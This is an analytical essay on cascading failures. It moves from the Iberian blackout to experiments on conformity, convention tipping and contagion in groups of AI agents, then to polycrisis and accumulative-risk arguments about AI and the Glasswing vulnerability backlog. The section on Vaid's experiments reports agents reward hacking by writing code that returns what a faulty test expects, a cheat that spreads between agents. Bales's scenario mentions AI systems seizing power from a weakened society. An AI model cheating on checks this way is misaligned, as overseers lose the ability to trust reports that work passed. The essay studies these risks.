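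According to the slides in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the grid had several weaknesses before the day of the Iberian power outage. Spain let the voltage on its main lines rise to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. Generators could disconnect at 435 or 440, as Meyer-Tien points out in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, so there was little or no safety margin. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Some conventional power stations that should have helped didn't follow the grid's requirements closely enough, and they faced no penalty for it. Spain also had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them on by hand.

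That day, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure to calm these oscillations. It reduced the flow on some lines, which raised the voltage, though not beyond the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, because it had sometimes been too low during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to switch on the rest.

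| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

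The disconnected generators had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage, which made more generators disconnect. The loss of their output also reduced the current on some lines, which raised the voltage further. Automatic systems cut off customers, as designed, but doing so corrects a shortage of power, not excess voltage.

The whole sequence took 27 seconds, but restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain. Both countries had power again by the next morning.

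Power Magazine reports that, according to the panel's analysis, none of these conditions would have caused the collapse alone. Most accidents need several things to go wrong, so the panel's simulations are more informative. They showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, which means the limited reserve was necessary for the collapse even though it wasn't sufficient. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the final report as calling ineffective voltage control "the key phenomenon in the incident".

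The panel also found that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to keep a grid's frequency steady. This ruled out a shortage of inertia, which some commentators had blamed. A plausible stressor may therefore be present at a disaster without having contributed to it.

The investigators are surer of the overall mechanism than of every step. pv magazine reports that several generator owners had no fault records from before the blackout, and that local grid operators had no production data for the smallest generators, mostly rooftop solar panels. As a result, the panel couldn't determine why some generators disconnected. Experts also disagree about whether the measures against the oscillations worked. The panel described them as successful in its slides, but EPRI, an American research institute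 for the power industry, judged them relatively ineffective because the oscillations were hardly dying down in the periods it analysed.

The panel did not assign blame, and the parties still dispute who was at fault. The association of large Spanish power companies accuses the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, of running the system that day with the year's lowest level of conventional generation (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026). In October 2026 Spain's competition regulator criticised Red Eléctrica for coordination failures (González, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, 2026). The regulator also warned that nobody has ever fully tested the procedure for restoring power. In November the energy company Repsol sued Spanish power firms for €120 million (Euronews, *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m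 over 2025 blackout*, 2026).

### Which of these features do AI-driven harms share?

With AI-driven harms, as in the blackout, a measure against one problem can reduce the safety margin for another. The steps Spanish operators took to calm the oscillations also raised the voltage. Similarly, a ministry under attack from AI-assisted intruders might take its website offline to protect its data, but lose its main way of correcting false articles.

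Organisations that rely on the same few AI models also risk common-cause failures, much as many Spanish generators disconnected at similar voltages. AI-driven harms such as break-ins, false articles and job losses work in dissimilar ways, and in the experiment by Bi and colleagues, dissimilar stressors produced synergies more often than similar ones. That is weak evidence about societies, but it counts against assuming that harms must be alike to reinforce each other.

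Sectors usually depend on each other less tightly than the networks in the two-network model do. A hospital that loses its computers can treat some patients using paper records, and a newspaper that stops trusting one chatbot can check a story by telephone. Such substitutes make an abrupt collapse less likely if people keep them in working order.

No one could have stopped the cascade in Spain in 27 seconds, but a wave of redundancies or a decline in critical thinking takes months or years, which gives governments and employers a chance to respond. They can also plan their response, as soil in a drought can't. But attackers, unlike a drought, can plan too. An intruder who knows that a hospital group is short of staff can choose to strike that week, which makes harmful combinations more common than they would be by chance.

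The largest difference is in what we can measure. A bank's accounts show its capital, and engineers know the voltage at which a generator may disconnect. No one knows the corresponding limit for a country's news media or its security teams. Rillig and his colleagues could compare treated soil with untreated soil from the same place, but nobody can expose randomly chosen countries to false news and use the rest as controls. Even on the Spanish grid, where instruments recorded events to the second, investigators lacked the data to explain every disconnection.

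## Do groups of AI agents show thresholds?

Researchers can run experiments on groups of AI agents that they can't run on countries. They can create hundreds of identical groups, disturb some, and then remove the disturbance to see which recover. In at least one such experiment, some groups passed a tipping point and stayed in the new state after the disturbance ended.

### Conformity against preference

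In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) put 50 agents, all copies of the same language model, in a group and assigned each agent one of two opposing opinions. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a list of what the others supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, even of their own earlier answers, and gained nothing by agreeing. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions.

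One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, always moved toward self-identification when they started evenly split. When 70% of a group started with biological sex classification, some groups still moved to self-identification and others did not. When 90% did, virtually every group settled on biological sex classification. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups of the same model always settled on renewable energy, whatever the starting split.

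Two numbers account for the difference. Let m be the balance of opinion in the group, which is 1 if every agent supports the opinion the model favours and −1 if every agent supports the other. The chance that an agent picks the favoured opinion is close to

½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number h is the strength of the model's own leaning, and β is the strength of conformity. At β = 0, agents choose at random.

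The group settles where the agents' choices reproduce the balance that already exists:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Suppose h is 0.2 and 90% of a group holds the disfavoured opinion, so m is −0.8. If β is 1.5, an agent picks the favoured opinion 14% of the time. That is more than the 10% who hold it now, so the favoured opinion's share grows and the group recovers. If β is 2, an agent picks it only 8% of the time, so its share shrinks.

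To find the boundary between these two cases, picture the right-hand side of the equation as a curve and the left-hand side as a straight line. The group can settle wherever they cross. The state in which most agents hold the disfavoured opinion disappears when the curve only just touches the line, because there the two have the same slope. The line's slope is 1 and the curve's is β(1 − m²), so m² = 1 − 1/β. Rearranging the equation gives h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Putting in the negative value of m gives the critical leaning:

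h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

A group whose leaning is stronger than the critical leaning, h_c, always recovers. A group with a weaker leaning can get stuck, but only if β is above 1, which is the same condition as the one on the loop gain. h_c is 0.14 at β = 1.5 and 0.27 at β = 2, so a group with a leaning of 0.2 always recovers in the first case but can get stuck in the second.

The table shows the share of agents that end up holding the favoured opinion when h is 0.2. The push moves 90% of the group to the other opinion and then stops.

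| | No push | After the push |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker conformity (β = 1.5) | 97% | 97% |
| Stronger conformity (β = 2) | 99% | 6% |

Neither stronger conformity nor the push does lasting harm alone, but together they flip the group to the disfavoured side. Without a push, stronger conformity helps slightly, so the interaction would remain under any change of scale. Even at β = 2, a push would wear off unless it carried the group past the ridge at m = −0.43, where about 71% of agents are on the disfavoured side.

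De Marzo and colleagues tested for hysteresis by adding stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. They moved in steps from 30 stubborn agents on one side to 30 on the other, and then back. With the gender pair, the group flipped at different points on the way out and on the way back. In another test, 35 stubborn agents joined a group of 50 and later left, and the group kept the opinion they had brought. But with renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced no lasting change.

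The paper calls such shifts irreversible, which is true only in that they don't reverse by themselves. By the same equations, with β at 2 and h at 0.2, it would take about 20 stubborn opponents to tip a group of 50 into the disfavoured opinion. Once those opponents had left, three stubborn supporters would be enough to tip it back, because the agents' own leaning would help them. If the model had no leaning, tipping the group would be equally hard in both directions.

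A stuck state was possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini, but something has to push a group into that state first. The team checked the boundary on 20 random pairs for each model by starting groups at 95% on the disfavoured side. The boundary separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered. "Misaligned" in the paper means only that a group holds the opinion its model leans against, and some of the pairs are trivial, such as cats and dogs.

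The setting also favours conformity. Each agent saw every other agent's opinion, had only two options, and received no facts or arguments. The researchers also turned off or minimised step-by-step reasoning for most of the models. An agent that has only other agents' opinions to rely on has little reason to disagree with the majority, and one that could look things up might conform less.

The S-shaped curve held for five wordings of the question and for groups of 20 to 500 agents, although rewording the question could move a pair across the boundary. In larger groups, the leaning tended to weaken while conformity stayed level or grew. Larger models mostly conformed more than smaller ones from the same family. Neither trend suggests that the problem will go away as developers deploy more and better agents.

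### How large does a committed minority have to be?

Researchers have also studied stubborn minorities in groups of people. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people for ten online groups and paid them to agree on a name for a pictured face, with a new random partner each round. Once a group had settled on a name, a committed minority planted by the researchers began to insist on another.

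In the five groups where this minority was below 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five where it was between 25% and 31%, at least 72% were. The largest minority that failed was 21%. In one case, a single extra person seems to have made the difference between failure and success, but this compares only one group of each kind, so chance may have played a part. Centola and colleagues don't expect the threshold to be 25% everywhere, and in their model it rises if people remember more past rounds.

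Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) gave language models a similar task in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Most groups had 24 agents, each of which remembered its last five rounds. The share of committed agents needed to change a group's choice ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which of two names the group had agreed on. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that had agreed on the less favoured name dropped it without any committed agents.

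The leaning h in De Marzo's equation would explain much of this range, since a minority needs far fewer members when it pushes with a model's leaning than when it pushes against it. But the leaning can be hard to detect beforehand. When choosing between two names, single agents picked each about equally often in the first round. A preference appeared only after they had exchanged a few names, so a developer who tested one agent at a time would have missed it.

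A measured threshold may also depend on how long the researchers watch. For most of their models, Ashery and colleagues counted a change only if it happened within 30 rounds. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated simple rule-following agents with no language models, and let the committed ones move around the network. In most settings, the minority eventually converted everyone if the simulation ran long enough. The "threshold" in such a system is the smallest minority that can convert everyone in the time available. Centola's groups may be different, since the few people who switched in the groups with small minorities later went back to the old name.

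### Cheating that spreads

Agents also copy what their teammates do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. An agent could honestly fail that test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the answer the faulty test expected, which the instructions forbade. Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the automatic check had accepted the work.

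One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table gives the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

(The 44% is probably so high because agents also read that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In a separate experiment, that one sentence raised cheating among agents with no cheat in view from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68.)

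These curves rise steeply at the first cheat and then flatten. In Granovetter's terms, 77% of the GPT-4.1 agents had a threshold of one, and hardly any had a threshold of two or three. Even one bad example is therefore unsafe in a group like that. However, about a third of the GPT-5.6 Terra agents still did not cheat after three examples. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model.

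To study how cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels showing what the check had accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

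This is good evidence of contagion, but it doesn't show a threshold for the group. Every network had one planted cheater, so we can't tell how the outcome changes with the number of planted cheaters, and the share of cheating agents rose round by round without a jump. A threshold may still exist. Like the cascades of failures, cheating should die out if each case leads to less than one new case on average. The share grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds, or about 40% a round, which puts these networks above that level. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was only 12% after three rounds. In networks that worked on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. We would expect both results near or below such a threshold, but locating it would require varying the number of links or warnings in small steps.

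Vaid's experiments also show how an automatic check that accepts the first cheat combines with silence from honest teammates. About 20% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when neither condition was present. Silence alone raised this to 64%, acceptance alone to 82%, and both together to about 96%. These figures come from separate experiments, so they are only roughly comparable. Adding the two separate increases to the 20% baseline would predict 126%, so the combined effect is antagonistic on the additive scale. Either condition alone leads most agents to cheat, which leaves few for the other to affect.

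The cheating habit carried over to new problems within a conversation but mostly did not pass to a new agent. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one accepted. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

### Harmful traders in a simulated market

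*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of harmful agents. Between 100 and 2,000 simulated agents exchanged messages over a social network and traded in a shared market for 30 days. The harmful agents bought an obscure asset, promoted it and sold once others had bought. A run counted as a collapse if the promotion spread beyond a set level while the asset's price or the ease of trading it was badly disturbed.

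| Agents in the market | Harmful share that gives a 50% chance of collapse | Number of harmful agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | about 5 |
| 300 | 3.7% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44 |

A larger market therefore takes more harmful agents to collapse, but they make up a smaller share of it. A rule such as "keep bad actors below 4%" would be safe for 100 agents but disastrous for 2,000. A fixed limit on their number that was safe for a small market would be stricter than necessary for a large one, because the same number of harmful agents did less damage in a larger market.

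The figures for the two largest markets are uncertain. In both, the chance of collapse reached 50% only at the highest harmful share tested, and each setting had 12 runs. Leaving out the market of 2,000 makes the decline gentler but doesn't remove it.

The threshold is also less sharp than the word "collapse" suggests. With 300 agents, the chance of collapse rose from 10% to 90% as the harmful share grew by 2.8 percentage points. That is about eight more harmful agents, a wide range when the midpoint is 11. Collapse is a yes-or-no label based on a cut-off in a severity score. The score itself rises smoothly through the same range, so some of the sharpness comes from the cut-off.

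It isn't clear how much this has to do with AI. At most five of the 100 agents in the smallest market were language models, and at most ten of the 2,000 in the largest. The rest followed programmed rules. When Zhang and colleagues removed the language models, the boundary still fell from 4.75% with 100 agents to 3.0% with 1,000, though with six runs per setting the trend could be due to chance. The experiment seems to be about how promotions spread through networks of traders of any kind.

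The team changed four properties of the agents, in markets of 300 and 1,000 agents, to find out what moves the boundary. Doubling the average number of connections lowered it by 1.7 percentage points. Changing any one of the other three properties (how many messages agents could take in, how strongly they conformed, and how consistently they acted on evidence) moved it by 0.4 points or less, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Raising all four together lowered it by 1.8 points, so nearly all of the joint effect came from the connections. There is little sign that the properties amplified each other, though the results are too noisy to rule out a small interaction.

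Reducing all four properties together raised the boundary by 4.6 percentage points. Relative to the boundary's usual level, this is similar in size to the 1.8-point change in the other direction. The boundary at these two sizes averages 3.3% in the main experiment, so lowering it by 1.8 points divides it by about 2.2, and raising it by 4.6 points multiplies it by about 2.4.

Conformity decided the outcome in De Marzo's groups but barely mattered in Zhang and colleagues' market, probably because each of De Marzo's agents already saw everybody's opinion. In the market, a message has to reach an agent before the agent can conform to it. When the researchers stopped harmful messages from travelling beyond the first recipient, the chance of collapse never reached 50% at any proportion of harmful agents they tested. Hiding the manipulated prices from the agents hardly moved the boundary. The threshold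 depends on how far the promotion spreads, and feedback through prices adds little. The experiment doesn't test whether the market would recover after the harmful agents were gone, so it gives no evidence of a tipping point.

Other kinds of manipulation had very different boundaries. Promoters with large followings caused a collapse at a harmful share between 0.3% and 1%. Traders who placed fake orders needed 10% to 15%. Traders who faked sales to each other never caused a collapse, even at 12%.

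### When agents look after themselves

A group can also fail without any harmful members, if each agent puts its own user first. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for games about shared resources, some selfish and some meant to serve the group. They ran the strategies as code in groups of 4 to 256.

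In one game, players choose whether to contribute to a common fund, which doubles the contributions and shares them out equally. Each contribution adds the same amount to the group's total, so the rules contain no threshold. But with strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, the total collapsed when the share of cooperative players fell to around 40%. Like Granovetter's rioters, many of these strategies depended on how many others took part, and contributed only while enough other players did. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote strategies that did fairly well even when every player had selfish instructions.

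Gemini's advantage didn't carry over to a game in which players harvest a resource that regrows. Its strategies managed the resource well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 even the cooperative ones achieved only half of the possible welfare. In a third game, at least half of the players must contribute to prevent a disaster. A sharp loss in that game comes partly from this rule, so it is weaker evidence about the models.

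Willis and colleagues also simulated users who copy the setups of more successful users. In groups of four, the users ended up with 57% to 91% of the possible welfare, depending on the game. In groups of 64, selfish setups took over and welfare fell to between 4% and 23%. Two group sizes aren't enough to show whether welfare declines gradually or suddenly as groups grow.

### Two loads on a single agent

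A single agent can break down abruptly too. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, varied how many facts about its surroundings an agent had to track and how many of those facts each action depended on. In a puzzle about moving objects between rooms, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded at size 5 and always failed at size 20 or above. The number of facts each action depended on mattered only at size 10. In a navigation task, increasing either number reduced success across much of the range, so an increase that was harmless in an easy task could cause failure in a harder one.

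Song and Cai doubled the size at each step of the main experiment, which can make a gradual decline look sudden. A finer scan of the puzzle put the boundary at a size of about 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and between 10 and 19 for three other models. Song and Cai call the pattern a "finite-grid phase transition" but don't claim that it is a phase transition in the physics sense. They chose the puzzle for their main tests partly because success had dropped sharply in pilot runs, so it may not be typical. All four models are small or old, and a current model would probably reach its limit at a larger size.

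When the agent failed, it had usually lost track of its surroundings about two steps before its first impossible move. In a team, it could pass false statements to other agents during those two steps, before any invalid action revealed the problem. This is one way an overload in a single agent could start an error cascade like those in Xie's model.

### What carries over to deployed agents

Tests of single agents can miss what a group will do. This is the best-supported lesson for deployed systems. Vaid's and Ashery's experiments both support it, and it holds wherever a threshold lies, even if there isn't one.

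The numerical thresholds, by contrast, shouldn't be used outside the experiments, because they shifted with the model and sometimes with the wording of the question. Deployed agents also differ from the experimental ones. They can check facts, which should weaken conformity, but they also keep records and reuse each other's work, which gives a bad example more time to spread.

A mixture of models should help if some of them resist. A network in which every second agent behaved as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's tests would have fewer paths for a cheat to spread. A mixture would help less against a shift in opinion. De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models lean the same way on most questions, so a push that exploits a shared leaning could move all of them.

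Operators can also restart a group of agents, which is not possible with a lake or a society. A company that notices a problem can replace every agent with a fresh copy with no memory of earlier work, and Vaid's results suggest that this removes most of the habit. This works only if the company also cleans whatever the new agents will read. An accepted cheat in a code library or shared memory remains after the restart, and according to Vaid, it is an open question whether it can cause lasting misbehaviour.

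## Could AI-driven harms combine into a collapse of society?

Two philosophers argue that ordinary AI harms could damage society beyond repair, even if the harms don't start with an AI system that tries to seize power. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a "polycrisis", a set of crises that make one another worse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes small harms that build up over the years until some event brings society down. Neither philosopher claims that this will happen. Bales compares the work to NASA's studies of how a space mission could fail, which don't have to show that any one failure is likely.

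### Bales's three premises

Bales assumes that power stays divided among many people, companies and governments. In this scenario, change is fast, but people can keep up with it if they use AI tools and make their institutions more agile. AI agents become common, but none pursues a single goal without limit. AI keeps improving and spreads through the economy, the armed forces and research. These assumptions set aside the familiar stories about a runaway superintelligence.

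The first premise is that AI will cause several different harms. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, falling wages or rising unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. The premise doesn't require all of them, and it is easy to accept because some have already begun. But the number of harms means little by itself because, as Bales points out, anyone could make the list longer by counting Monday's disinformation separately from Tuesday's.

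The second premise is that the harms interact with large synergy under the additive rule, meaning that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Only about a third of the results in the broad counts of ecological experiments were synergistic, so this premise needs its own evidence.

The third premise is that the total damage would cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Examples include extinction, a permanent dictatorship, and a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover.

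Bales describes three ways this could happen. Power could become concentrated in a few states, companies or people, who keep it through surveillance and autonomous weapons. Competition could push governments and companies to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, until people can no longer take those decisions back. Or AI systems could seize power from a society too weak to resist, which would require less capable systems than a takeover today would.

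In the first two cases, society keeps working, but for the wrong people or the wrong goals. Bales comes closest to describing a collapse in a footnote, which notes that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war. The argument is therefore mainly about a permanent loss of control.

The second premise is also in some tension with the first way to catastrophe, because the premise depends on AI weakening governments, while that catastrophe requires governments or companies stronger than any today. Bales replies that AI could weaken some states and strengthen others, or weaken a state until someone stages a coup and then strengthen the new regime. Both are possible, but each adds a step that needs its own support.

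### Four ways to weaken the response

Bales mentions a few pairs of harms that could interact. For example, cyberattacks could make it harder to keep weapon designs secret. But the main argument for the second premise is that some harms reduce society's capacity to respond to problems, which makes every other harm worse. Bales gives four ways this could happen.

Unemployment and inequality could break the social contract. Bales draws on books by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson to describe people who compete for a place in the elite, lose, and turn against those who succeed. Other people who feel left behind support them, and the unrest weakens the state.

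Dealing with some AI harms could also use up the capacity to deal with others. Bales gives the example of Covid, which at its peak left British hospitals with little capacity for anything else. Repeated disasters can tire people out until they stop trying.

Rich people might not notice the harm or have much reason to stop it. An accident that closes a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one. Finally, disinformation could leave people with false beliefs and little trust in accurate sources, so they can't agree on what the problem is.

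These four mechanisms differ in how long their effects would last. An overloaded team catches up when the work eases, unless exhausted staff have already left. A loss of trust or a hostile political movement could last much longer. Wealth also protects people better from some harms than from others. Even private hospitals need electricity and working computers, so a large blackout or cyberattack would give rich people a reason to act.

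### A slow build-up and a sudden end

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large event, such as a superintelligent system pursuing a goal that conflicts with human survival. She cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats such a catastrophe as a "single decisive event" and the moment humanity failed. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller AI harms gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total changes the climate.

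Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

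Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. After years of false stories, they distrust one another and their governments, so efforts to restore order fail. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors in the confusion. Countries busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

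In the picture of the ball and the valley, the slow harms lower the ridge and the cyberattack pushes the ball over it. But the attack causes a blackout across three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the story doesn't show how much the earlier harms contributed. An event that society could survive today but not in 2040 would illustrate the hypothesis better.

The disagreement with Ord may also be smaller than it looks. Someone who defines the catastrophe as the final collapse could accept Kasirzadeh's whole account and still call the collapse the decisive event. The practical difference is in what causes the collapse. If Kasirzadeh is right, reducing surveillance, fraud and job losses also reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe, and a government that watches only for superintelligence will miss part of the danger.

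Kasirzadeh answers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to Covid, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. Covid is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but poor evidence that a collapse would last, because societies kept functioning during it and largely recovered.

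Connections can also protect the things they link, as when banks share a small loss. Arnscheidt and colleagues compare this to tying together 100 ladders that lean against a wall. Each ladder is then much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. We can't learn from past collapses how much connections raise the chance of a global one.

The other objection is that nobody could track so many small harms or predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is this complex, and that monitoring could show when the damage approaches a critical threshold. Locating those thresholds is outside the scope of her paper, but she suggests that researchers could set them using risk assessments, past trends, expert opinion and regular updates. She also leaves open how different kinds of feedback interact. Until someone locates a threshold, a rise in AI harms is only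 weak evidence for her hypothesis, and society's survival so far doesn't count against it.

### Amplification without a tipping point

If one harm weakens a society's ability to respond, and the next cyberattack does more damage as a result, the first harm has amplified the second. Arnscheidt and colleagues use "amplification" to describe how an event leads to a catastrophe much larger than its direct impact, and they note that this can happen without a tipping point. For example, the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade, but the blockage didn't sustain itself, and ships began to move again once crews had freed the vessel.

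A tipping point also needs reinforcing feedback strong enough to keep the change going. Bales describes a possible loop in which disinformation makes a society work less well, the resulting unemployment alienates more people, and their alienation makes them more susceptible to disinformation.

Suppose that a 10% increase at any point in this loop causes an 8% increase at the next. The loop has four links, and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.41, so an initial 10% increase in the effect of disinformation adds a further 4.1% after one trip round the loop. The next trip adds 1.7% and the one after that 0.7%, until the total levels off at about 17%, which is 1.7 times the initial increase.

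| Strength of each link | Further increase per unit, one trip round | Final size of a 10% increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 10.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 54% |
| 1 or more | 1 or more | keeps growing until something else limits it |

The loop tips the system only if the four strengths multiply to at least 1. One strong link could make up for three weak ones. For example, if three links each had a strength of 0.8, the fourth would need a strength of about 2. Bales says that such loops are especially worrying when the intensification fades slowly or not at all, which is the same condition. Bales doesn't estimate the strength of any link. Sienicki and Sienicki say that, in general, reinforcing effects may stay bounded, and that researchers have to establish the direction and strength of those effects in each system.

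They also ask for separate evidence at every step of a path to catastrophe. Their example has six steps: a hazardous use of AI causes real damage, the damage spreads, efforts to stop it fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, it fails to recover, and the loss becomes permanent. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole path would have only a 12% chance. Evidence that AI makes cyberattacks easier would support only the first step or two.

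Bales could accept all of this, because the aim was only to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study. The arithmetic also applies to one particular path, and there may be many others. Even if each path is unlikely, the chance that at least one of them occurs could be worrying. But the paths may share a step that is unlikely to happen. If societies usually manage to stop damage from spreading, nearly all of the paths become less likely.

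### Harms that offset each other

Bales accepts that harms can also reduce one another. A dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation of AI, which would limit other harms. Governments that use AI well might respond to problems better than they do now. A society in crisis might be more wary of giving AI systems power, although Bales doubts that this would leave it better off overall.

The paper sets these offsetting effects aside because it is about scenarios in which things go badly wrong, and Bales expects the harmful interactions to dominate in those. That is reasonable for describing a danger, but we can't infer from the argument how common such scenarios are, because it considers only those in which the offsetting effects are outweighed. An estimate of the risk would have to include the offsetting effects.

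One harm can also directly reduce another, as when an internet outage slows the spread of false news. Institutions learn too, and they have more time to do so when harms arrive slowly, as most of those Kasirzadeh describes do. But slow harms are easier to ignore than sudden ones.

### The backlog of software flaws

Exhausted capacity is probably the easiest of Bales's four mechanisms to check, because the people who repair software leave public records. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, launched Project Glasswing, which lets security researchers use its advanced models to find flaws in important software. The researchers report many of these flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, who are often volunteers.

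By November 2, Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings from Glasswing. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the company's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, while another 4,866 had gone to maintainers. Since September 8, findings had grown by 11,813 and fixes by 15, according to the analysis behind these figures, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

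The true repair record is better than this. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the analysis with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 patched flaws, including some whose maintainers never replied to the report. That is about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported, whereas the ledger marks only one in 23 as fixed. Anthropic also updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so a count over eight weeks may miss recent repairs. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone, but even by the dashboard's count, most of the reported flaws are still unpatched.

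Much of the delay comes before the repair. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but could review only about 6,000 by hand. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, which left the checking to them.

That work can be considerable. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic. Nineteen described no real flaw, six described minor ones, and nine were still undecided. Severity ratings don't always help maintainers choose what to do first. KIberblick cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

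So one kind of response capacity is overloaded. It is less clear that the overload has done much harm. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. Those 442 are about 0.5% of the 93,450 flaws published in 2026 by November 9, so they are weak evidence about software in general.

Two out of 442 is a low share, but attackers may exploit more of these flaws later. If the share stayed the same, the number of exploited flaws would grow in proportion to the number published. If the backlog had pushed defenders past a threshold, we would expect attackers to exploit a rising share, because more flaws would stay open for longer. A single count can't show whether the share is rising, and it could hide a jump in a few badly overloaded projects.

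Both sides have also started to adapt. Since October 26, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, because it was receiving so many. In November, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would disclose serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, instead of waiting 90 days for both. A shorter deadline may speed up repairs, and it gives attackers less time to find the same flaw while users are unaware of it. But if a maintainer with a long backlog misses the deadline, disclosure could alert attackers to an unfixed flaw. The change could therefore act as balancing feedback in well-staffed projects but make matters worse in overloaded ones.

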